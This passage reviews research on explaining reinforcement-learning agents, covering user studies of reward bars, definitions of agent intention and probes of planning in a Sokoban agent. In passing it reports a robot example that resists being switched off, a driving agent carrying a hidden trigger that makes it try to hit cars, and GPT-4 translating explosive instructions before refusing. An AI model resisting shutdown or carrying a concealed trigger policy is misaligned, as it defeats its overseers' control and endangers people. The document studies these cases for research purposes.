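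The study also counts an answer as correct if it matches the reward used in training, but an agent doesn't always learn to pursue that reward. For the CoinRun agents that ignored the coin they were rewarded for reaching, a good explanation would lead people to answer "reach the end of the level", and the researchers would mark them wrong. Towers and colleagues also saw their agents occasionally make moves that looked poor for the assigned goal, which could have misled a careful participant.

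### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared description with prediction in one experiment. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. It gained points for damaging enemy forts and lost points for damage to towns, cities and friendly forts.

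All participants saw the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted the agent's target, then saw what it attacked. One group received no explanation, a second saw reward bars, which split each action's value into six rewards, a third saw saliency maps of the objects that most affected those values, and a fourth saw both. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score.

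People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). To separate the two effects, Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, and again found a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent's estimates, which included large penalties for damaging friendly forts even for actions that attacked an enemy. The agent had learned with SARSA, so its estimates still allowed for accidental attacks on its own side long after its random exploration had stopped. Only eight participants noticed that the estimates were too pessimistic. All eight were among the roughly half of participants who had seen the bars, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

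The prediction results were much less encouraging. No explanation was best at every decision, and no group improved with practice. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. A participant with both tried to weigh the agent's health, friend and enemy status, and the enemy's health before choosing another target. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although everyone had at least eight minutes per decision.

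The participants who best described the agent in general were sometimes the worst at predicting its actions. One reason may be that describing the agent only requires knowing which factors it weighs, while predicting an action also requires knowing how much weight each factor gets. A passenger may know that a car weighs progress against collisions and still not know whether it will brake at a gap of 30 metres. Participants also predicted each action before they saw its explanation, so the test measured what they had learned from earlier decisions rather than how well they could read the bars for the current one.

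### Priorities on a motorway

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues tested reward bars with driving and Pac-Man agents. Their motorway experiment had 127 participants and four simulated cars, each rewarded differently for going fast, changing lane and driving in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants judged which one the car prioritised or whether it was indifferent. The Pac-Man experiment had 159 participants and three agents.

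Each experiment had four groups. Two groups watched short videos, which the researchers selected either with HIGHLIGHTS or at random. The other two saw still images selected in the same two ways, together with reward bars. In both experiments, people with reward bars identified the agents' priorities significantly better than people without them. HIGHLIGHTS improved on random selection only in Pac-Man, and only without reward bars.

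The clearest motorway figures concern a car that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lane. These are the shares of people who ranked the two correctly:

| Selection of moments | Videos | Images with reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |
| Random | 18% | 44% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time, so the videos may have misled people. A car whose goal is to go fast has to keep changing lane to overtake, so on video it could easily look like a car whose goal is to change lane, whereas the bars distinguish the two. As in the Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, the benefit didn't extend to how people felt, and all four groups in the motorway study gave the same ratings of confidence and satisfaction.

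The task suited the bars well, though, because participants had to say which reward mattered more to the agent, and the bars showed a number for each named reward. For Pac-Man, the researchers had also used each agent's action values to help decide what it preferred, so the answer key was based partly on the same source as the explanation.

The agents used the hybrid reward architecture, in which each part of the value assumes a different future. The bars correctly showed the numbers that the agents added up to choose an action, but those numbers could overstate how much of each reward the agent would receive. Participants could still use them to rank the rewards, so a good score in this experiment doesn't mean that the bars would give a passenger accurate expectations about a drive.

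The motorway experiment also didn't include a question about why a car slowed for traffic. All the cars lost 3 points for a crash, but there were bars only for the three positive rewards, not for collisions. Anyone who wanted to know whether a car had braked to avoid a crash would have had to infer it from changes in those bars.

### Finding out what went wrong

People can find the cause of an agent's failure more easily if they know what the agent expected. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, 70 people without AI expertise watched agents fail to make coffee in a small game world because someone had moved, removed or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw, with each snapshot, a generated image of the scene in which the agent would have acted correctly. Participants then chose which object had changed and how from 16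 combinations.

The group with the extra images was right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the group without them. The group with the images also reported higher satisfaction and trust, and found the task less demanding. Self-ratings and accuracy can therefore rise together, but only the accuracy results show that the images helped. The failures had a single clear cause because the researchers had deliberately trained the agents to depend on one fixed layout, whereas a failure such as a car braking late may have several causes.

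*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) tested whether people could find what triggered a hidden fault in a motorway car. Whenever the car was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, it switched to a policy of trying to hit other vehicles. The participants were thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one AI or machine learning course. Eight could request clips by describing them, for example "starts in lane 2, ends in lane 4", and five browsed clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS.

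Four of the eight students who could request clips named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five in the HIGHLIGHTS group, who couldn't request them. These numbers are too small for a statistical comparison. Four of the five in the HIGHLIGHTS group had thought of the correct trigger early on, but three of them later gave it up for a vaguer one because they couldn't find clips to test it. Some complained that the clips showed the moments just before a crash but not what had caused it. The switch that leads to a crash can come earlier than the moments HIGHLIGHTS selects.

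Neither of these studies showed people any action values. An engineer with a value trace could search it for the moment when the preferred action changed, and might find the trigger faster that way than by browsing clips. But if the faulty policy had its own action values, as it did here, the engineer would need to know which policy was in control at each moment.

### Seafarers, drivers and engineers

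Most of these participants were lay people or students, and they looked at games or game-like simulations. Professionals might do better because they already know which details matter, or worse because they expect an agent to follow the rules they learned.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study with professionals, and it involved four experienced marine officers. Its system plans a ship's route by adding up seven costs for each candidate, including collision risk and breaches of the rules for avoiding other ships, and choosing the lowest total. To explain a turn, it compares the chosen route with another and reports the cost that improved most. This is much like a reward difference explanation that shows only the largest bar, except that the costs come from a planner rather than a trained critic.

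They also translated the costs into terms an officer would use. For instance, they expressed a lower collision cost as a greater distance between the ships at their closest approach. The officers' responses suggest that the explanations helped them understand the system's objectives, especially with several ships nearby, but could also increase their workload. The added workload matters because officers are likely to be busiest when explanations are most useful. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand or only in certain situations.

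*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 people from the maritime sector, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. The respondents looked at two traffic situations and mock-up explanations with importance scores for speed and rudder. They mostly agreed that the output was easy to understand and said it hadn't changed what they intended to do. But the mock-ups always matched the correct decision, and most respondents had already judged the situations as the researchers expected, so there was little to change. The survey doesn't show whether they would have noticed a bad recommendation.

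A short search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none with drivers or professional engineers as participants, and none that directly tested a value trace with anyone. Researchers still propose value margins as explanations for driving decisions. For example, *D'BEAST* (2026) explains why a simulated car prefers action A to action B by calculating Q(A) − Q(B) twice, once with the full training log and once with one bad experience left out.

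A direct test of value traces wouldn't be hard to run. Three groups of drivers could watch a video of the same car approaching a truck. The first would see only the video, the second would also see the state value over time, and the third would see the video with the margin between the estimated values of slowing and keeping speed. Everyone would then predict whether the car would still slow if the gap were ten metres longer, and the experimenters would check the predictions in the simulator. It would help to add a fourth group that sees a margin recorded from a different car. If those drivers were as confident as the ones with the correct trace but predicted less accurately, the trace would be making people confident whether or not it matched the car they were watching.

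## Can action values reveal an agent's intentions or reasons?

Drivers in a test like that would probably prefer "the car slowed to avoid hitting the truck" to any kind of trace. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, cite research in which people found explanations by purpose the most satisfying, even for the behaviour of an AI system. But a purpose is more than a value trace records. At p = 0.06, the invented car slows because 1.4 is more than 1.306, and an explanation of that could make any of four claims:

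| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Slowing had the highest estimated value | A log of the action values |
| The collision penalty made the difference | A separate value for each reward |
| The car expected a possible crash if it kept its speed | A forecast of that event that the agent learned along with its values |
| The car slowed in order to avoid a crash | Signs that the car wanted this outcome and acted for its sake |

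Action values alone don't always show why an agent chose an action. A car avoiding a queue can have the same two action values as a car avoiding a crash, and a collision component of −0.54 doesn't show how likely the crash is. Researchers disagree about how much such evidence reveals about intentions. Yau and colleagues infer intentions from their maps of expected visits, while Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that the action with the largest gain in value may not reflect what their ship intended.

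### Wanting, believing and acting on the belief

Criminal law needs a definition of intention, because killing someone on purpose is a different crime from killing someone by accident. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) applies the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's account of intention to reinforcement learning. On this account, someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief.

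A reinforcement-learning agent's reward is the closest thing it has to a desire. Ashton and Franklin argue that an agent could plausibly be said to desire an outcome if its designers reward it more for that outcome than for others. An action value is an amount of reward, so the higher estimate for slowing suggests that the car prefers what follows slowing to what follows keeping speed, but it doesn't identify what the car prefers. Reward decomposition narrows this down to a component of the reward, such as the collision penalty.

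Belief is harder to find because Q-learning doesn't store the risk of a crash separately, although a map of expected visits can recover it in small problems. Ashton and Franklin look for the belief in the policy instead, because the agent became more likely to slow if slowing led to the desired outcome more often during training. They concede that this may stretch the word "belief", because an agent without a model of the world can't work out whether an outcome is possible from where it is.

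Whether an agent acts because of a belief about crashes depends on its design. A DQN selects actions using its value estimates, but in an actor-critic agent the actor selects them, and its choices can differ from the actions the critic rates highest. Even in a DQN, each estimate is of total expected reward, and a belief about crashes is only one contributor to that total.

Duff also offers a test that doesn't mention belief directly, under which people intend the effects without which they would consider the action a failure. Ashton and Franklin suggest a similar test for agents with value functions, based on disappointment, but leave open how to measure it. The temporal-difference error δ is an obvious candidate. When the invented car slows and everything goes as expected, δ is zero. If it hits the truck anyway, δ = 0.5 + 0.9 × (−10) − 1.4 = −9.9. A crash would make slowing a failure, so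 by this test the car slowed to avoid one.

The test fails, however, if a tyre bursts and the drive ends with no further reward. Then δ = 0.5 − 1.4 = −0.9, which is also a disappointment, but the car didn't slow to protect its tyres. The test makes sense only for events the action could bring about, and a value trace doesn't show which events those are.

### The car behind

When the car slows behind the truck, it also delays any driver behind it, but it would be odd to say that it slowed in order to do that. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a definition that distinguishes intended outcomes from side effects. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

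In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to collect the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so its destruction was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

The same test works for the invented car at p = 0.06:

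| Guaranteed even if the car keeps its speed | Q(keep) | Q(slow) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.306 | 1.4 | slow |
| No crash | 1.9 | 1.4 | keep |
| A delay for the car behind | 1.306 | 1.4 | slow |

Without the risk of a crash, the car would have no reason to slow, so by this definition it intends to avoid a crash. Delaying the car behind makes no difference to the choice. Even if the designers had subtracted 0.05 for delaying others, slowing would be worth 1.35, still more than 1.306, and the delay would be a side effect that the car accepts despite the small penalty.

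Suppose a different car has an empty road ahead and gets a bonus of 0.6 for holding up the car behind. Slowing is worth 2.0 and keeping speed is worth 1.9, so it slows too. If the car behind were certain to be late anyway, keeping speed would be worth 2.5 and this car would not slow, so it intends the delay. Someone who saw only that slowing had the higher value could not tell the two cases apart.

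An agent can also intend an outcome as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that can fetch coffee only by resisting attempts to switch it off, and they count the resistance as intended. Similarly, a car might slow to hold back the traffic behind it and keep a gap open for its own lane change. The car would not need to slow if the gap were certain to stay open.

When no single outcome would be enough to change the choice, the full definition uses a smallest set of outcomes that together would. It also counts an outcome as intended only in the circumstances where the action causes it. At p = 0.06, keeping speed would not have led to a crash in 94 cases out of 100, so the car didn't intentionally avoid one in those cases.

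This definition covers what lawyers call direct intent, which requires that the agent desired the outcome. A broader notion, indirect intent, also includes almost certain side effects. Someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends the deaths on board. Under the broader notion, whether the agent intended to delay the car behind it depends on whether it foresaw the delay. It couldn't have foreseen the delay if its state doesn't include vehicles behind it. If it does, an entry for delaying others in an expected-visit map would be evidence of foresight, but the entry could look the same whether the agent wanted the delay or merely accepted it.

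Reward decomposition comes close to the test in the table. Without the collision term, keeping speed has a value of 1.846, which is higher than the value of slowing, so the collision penalty was enough to change the choice. But the car behind has no row of its own unless the designers included a separate reward term for it.

### What values determine about the reward

If wanting has something to do with reward, it would help to know which rewards fit a given set of values. Suppose that each action leads to a single known next state, that the values are exact, and that the agent always takes the action with the highest one. The Bellman equation can then be turned round:

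r = Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′)

For a second of slowing, this gives the car a reward of 1.4 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.5. A researcher who knew the discount factor, the values and where each action leads could reconstruct every reward. A trained network's values are estimates, so the reconstruction would be rough. If each value could be wrong by up to 0.1, the reward could be wrong by up to 0.19.

Chance makes even exact action values less informative. When the agent keeps its speed, the formula gives a reward of 0.406 if the road is clear and 10.306 if there is a crash, but the true reward is 1. The average of the two results, weighted by their 94% and 6% chances, is 1, so the values determine the expected reward for that step but not the reward for each outcome.

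Suppose another designer gives a reward of 1.6 for a second of keeping speed if it leads to a clear road and −8.4 if it leads to a crash. The average reward for that second is 0.94 × 1.6 − 0.06 × 8.4 = 1, so Q(keep) is still 1.306. But a crash now brings a total of −17.4 instead of −8, and a clean pass brings 2.5 instead of 1.9. An explanation of how bad a crash is for this car would have to be quite different, even though its action values are the same.

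Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change S′-redistribution, since it moves reward among the possible next states, S′, without changing the average. They also discuss a second kind, potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward for every step to

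r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping never changes which policies are best. The potential must be zero for any state in which the episode has ended. Let Φ be 1 for the state behind the truck and 0 everywhere else. Both actions there earn 1 less, so their values fall from 1.306 and 1.4 to 0.306 and 0.4. The margin is still 0.094, so the car still slows. The step into this state earns 0.9 extra, which cancels the discounted later loss, so earlier choices don't change either.

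It can change an explanation, however. Suppose the potential is instead 1 on the clear road, −10 in the crash and 0 behind the truck. Keeping speed then earns 1.9 or −8 immediately, slowing earns 1.4 immediately, and the next step always earns nothing. The action values behind the truck are still 1.306 for keeping speed and 1.4 for slowing. With the original rewards, temporal decomposition showed that slowing loses 0.5 now and gains 0.594 a second later. With the new ones, it shows a gain of 0.094 now and nothing later. The car drives the same way with either set of rewards, but it seems to give up something for the future only with the original ones.

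This is a problem for the Lunar Lander explanations, in which the reasons for firing the main engine were mostly shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad. If those rewards are potential shaping, removing them wouldn't change the best way to fly, but it would remove the listed reasons. The CLIP bonus for a driving agent, however, depends on which action the agent takes, so it isn't potential shaping and can make the car slow down where it otherwise wouldn't.

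*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much of the reward remains open for different kinds of values. The first two rows here follow its results, and the last follows from multiplying every reward by ten:

| What is known exactly | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Every action value | How each step's expected reward is divided among possible next states |
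| Every advantage | The same, plus any potential shaping |
| Only the best action in each state | Both of these, plus at least the scale of the rewards |

Each row is calculated from the one above by discarding information, first the state value and then the margins. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a quantity leaves something about the reward ambiguous, anything calculated from that quantity does too. A value margin is the difference between two advantages, so it can't determine the reward any better than the advantages do.

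They also point out that the ambiguity is often harmless. Someone who only wants to compute good driving can use any reward that leads to it. But two rewards that lead to the same driving may stop doing so when the risk changes. The values of the car with the −8.4 penalty match the original car's only at a 6% risk. If the risk fell to 5.3% and both cars learned the new values, the original car would slow and the other would keep its speed.

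In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) try to infer a vehicle's priorities from a single action. They simulate other actions it could have taken and score each by how closely its outcome matches what the vehicle did. They then fit weights to five measures, including a safe following distance, a higher speed and a lower speed. In one example, the explanation for a car slowing when another overtook it is that "green wishes to prioritise safety".

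The method assumes that the vehicle acts to maximise some reward, so it will attribute a wish to the vehicle whatever the vehicle does. Slowing down usually both lowers a car's speed and lengthens the gap ahead, so one action is weak evidence about which of them mattered. Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 scenes from German motorways, but the scores measured whether it found which vehicles influenced each other, not whether the wishes were right.

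### A reward need not be a goal

A researcher who has the designers' reward formula still may not know what the agent pursues. Ashton and Franklin's suggestion implies that the CoinRun agents could be said to desire the coin, but they ran past it to the end of the level. The critic isn't a reliable guide either, since its value estimates didn't match the actor's behavior at the end wall.

To deal with this, Ward and colleagues give a second definition of intention, based only on behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when that outcome is guaranteed. In the original CoinRun experiments, researchers placed a coin directly in front of the agent, making the reward practically certain. The agent still carried on to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end of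 the level when a coin was in front of them, so they did intend to get it.

This test shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for the first agent. Ward and colleagues note that checking every combination of outcomes would be infeasible. Still, this test is a much better basis for a claim about goals than the reward formula, and it doesn't require action values.

A driving agent would be harder to test in this way. A researcher could make the truck harmless in the simulator, so that the car passes through it without damage, but leave its appearance unchanged. A trained DQN would receive the same state and slow exactly as before. By the behavioural definition, the car would not intend to avoid a crash, although it may have learned to slow only because of crashes. Retraining it with harmless trucks would probably change its behaviour, but also produce a different agent.

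The definition avoids this by treating an agent as something that adapts its policy to every change in its world. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and original definitions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains from the change. A network with fixed weights can adapt only to changes it can observe, and only as well as its training allows. The agent therefore has to be able to see the guarantee, as it could see the coin, and needs some experience of similar scenes.

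A visible change can affect more than the outcome in question. Ward and colleagues found an example with the language model GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making an explosive into English but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with explosives until the user mentioned them, or the mention may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. In the second case, they say, teaching the user may still have been intentional.

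### Does intention need a plan?

Ashton and Franklin argue that a car doesn't need a plan for overtaking in order to intend to overtake. They compare model-free agents, which learn actions by trial and error without a model of the world, to people acting on intuition or habit. An experienced driver brakes for a red light without deliberating, and most people would still say the driver braked intentionally. Duff's three conditions don't mention a plan either.

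Another argument for attributing intentions to algorithms is practical. Some laws define a wrong by its purpose, such as deceiving a customer or driving a competitor out of business. If nobody can attribute intentions to an algorithm, those laws can't be applied to what it does.

The comparison with habit is weaker than it looks. Markus Schlosser, one of the philosophers Ashton and Franklin rely on, holds that a habitual action is intentional only if the person once consciously formed a relevant intention. A driver who stops at red lights out of habit, for example, first learned to do so in order to avoid accidents. Nobody has shown a comparable moment in the training of a DQN. Ashton and Franklin conclude more cautiously that model-free agents can perhaps be called intentional only when considered together with the environment they trained in. They add that explaining such an intention requires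 a model of the world, which the agent doesn't have. On this view, a researcher who has the value trace but not the training data is missing part of what makes the action intentional.

The opposing tradition, associated with the philosopher Michael Bratman, ties intention to planning. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) follows this tradition and uses "intention" to mean the state of the world that an agent plans towards. Some older AI programs stored their intentions explicitly, so anyone could look them up in the code, but a trained network doesn't store them this way. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that agents trained by reinforcement learning plan implicitly, but if any successful training counts as planning, requiring an agent to plan excludes very little.

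A stricter requirement would be that the agent represents a future outcome and chooses an action because it leads there. A DQN's values don't show this, since the same value can correspond to two different routes. Ward and colleagues' first definition is also demanding, because it depends on what the agent would prefer according to its own causal model of the world, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how far real systems use such a model.

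Which side is right matters little to someone reading a value trace, because each account requires something the trace doesn't contain. Ashton and Franklin require the training environment, the planning view requires a plan, and Ward and colleagues require a causal model or tests in changed scenes.

### Measuring intention from behaviour

Cano Córdoba and colleagues measure how well an agent's behaviour fits a suspected intention, such as hitting a pedestrian. They use a model of the traffic to calculate three probabilities of reaching the event from a given state: with the agent's own policy, with the policy that makes the event most likely, and with the policy that makes it least likely. Two measures follow:

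Scope of agency = P(most likely) − P(least likely)

Intention quotient = [P(agent) − P(least likely)] / [P(most likely) − P(least likely)]

The scope of agency measures how much the agent could influence the event. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as possible to cause the event and 0 if the agent does as much as possible to prevent it. If the scope is at least 0.5, the researchers count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it.

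In the main example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a crossing when the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. For a fair comparison, the analysis excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Over the moments before the collision, the quotient is 0.73, close to the upper threshold, but the scope is only 0.18 because by then the car could do little to change what happened. A lawyer could not determine from this drive alone whether the car intended the collision.

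So the method generates variations of the scene in which the road is less slippery, the pedestrian more cautious or the truck absent. With 21 scenes, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope 0.50, and the method found evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. In a separate comparison, three driving agents faced the same situation:

| Agent | Scenes | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
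|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against it |

The variations are the most useful part of this method. The three agents were almost impossible to tell apart in the original scene, but a single variation in which the car had more influence could separate them.

However, the quotient can't distinguish an aim from a side effect. Suppose the invented car always delays the car behind when it slows and never does when it keeps its speed. For the event "the car behind is late", the scope of agency is 1 and, since the car slows, the intention quotient is also 1. The method therefore gives its strongest possible evidence of intention for an outcome that doesn't affect the car's choice. A car with no penalty for collisions that simply drove as fast as it could might also score high for hitting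 pedestrians, although its designers would be to blame only for negligence.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because they don't know what the agent believes. They leave the case of agents with several conflicting intentions to future work. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) presents the two measures as a way to examine an agent's behaviour after it has caused harm. It seems right to use them this way, as a reason to investigate further.

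Montese and colleagues infer intentions from recorded driving in the nuScenes dataset, without access to the vehicle's software. They build a policy graph by describing each moment with eleven features, such as speed, lane position and whether a pedestrian is ahead, and counting how often each action leads from one description to another. They then define possible desires by hand, each as a set of situations and the actions that would fulfil it there. For example, the car fulfils the desire to let a pedestrian cross when it brakes or stops near a crossing with a pedestrian ahead. The strength of an intention is the probability, calculated from the graph, that the car will go on to fulfil the desire.

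In one scene, the car is moving into a lane when another vehicle cuts in without signalling. Before the vehicle cuts in, the intention to keep to the lane scores 0.993. Six recorded frames later, when the car has almost stopped on the lane divider, lane keeping has fallen below the threshold of 0.5 and a lane change to the right scores 0.589. The scores are clear as forecasts, because a car travelling forward in its lane will almost certainly continue, and lane keeping includes going straight, accelerating and braking.

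They explain much less about why the car acted as it did. At the later moment the car braked, and the graph links this to a tiny increase of 0.008 in the intention to change lane to the left, which is not a good explanation. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car was probably avoiding an obstacle. The graph couldn't show this reason because avoiding obstacles wasn't on their list of desires.

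Across all 830 drives, the method could attribute at least one intention 75.7% of the time, and the car then fulfilled an attributed desire with a probability of 92.0%. These figures measure how often the list of desires predicts the driving, but they can't confirm that the car had those desires. Some of the labels also imply more than the data can support. For example, driving past a stop sign without braking fulfils a desire called "Ignore Stop Sign", although a driver who never saw the sign would do the same.

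A value margin would complement this graph by showing what the car's own estimates favoured at that moment. The graph shows only where the car's behaviour tends to lead, which the margin does not show.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Better evidence about what an agent expects can come from inside its network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull the boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has a memory and runs three rounds of calculation before each move, but it has no explicit model of the game.

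Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for such sequences, they trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's internal activity. The probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. They did far better than similar probes given only the picture of the board, so the network was probably representing these future moves itself.

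Together, the probes' outputs usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the agent first represents a short route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes matched its later behaviour more and more closely, as they would if it were using the time to plan.

None of this proves that the routes affect the agent's moves. A probe might pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use. So Bush and colleagues edited the routes. They built puzzles with a short and a long solution, where the agent would normally take the short one. During play, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long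 route. For comparison, they made edits of similar strength with patterns from untrained, random probes:

| Edited layer | Agent takes longer path | Same, random patterns | Agent pushes box the longer way | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five probes, but the difference is still large in the last layer for both kinds of edit. When the researchers interfered with the agent, it solved the puzzle by a different route.

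The probes show which route the agent expects to take, and the edits show that this expectation helps produce its moves. Action values don't provide this kind of evidence. The findings are substantial evidence that the agent meets Duff's second and third conditions, believing that an action may lead somewhere and acting because of it. They also complicate the debate over planning, since an agent without an explicit world model may still plan.

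The evidence comes mainly from one agent in one puzzle. The researchers also report signs of planning in a small Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Planning is unusually useful in Sokoban, and the agent's memory is laid out like the board, which makes its routes easier to find. A motorway agent that chooses among six actions once a second may do well without planning.

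Researchers could test this by training a similar probe to read which lane the car will be in five seconds from now, editing that part of the network's activity, and checking whether the car changes lane. If it did, they could say that the network had predicted the lane change and that the car acted partly because of that prediction. To find out what the lane change was for, they would still have to guarantee possible outcomes, such as a clear road ahead, and see which of them made the car stay in its lane.
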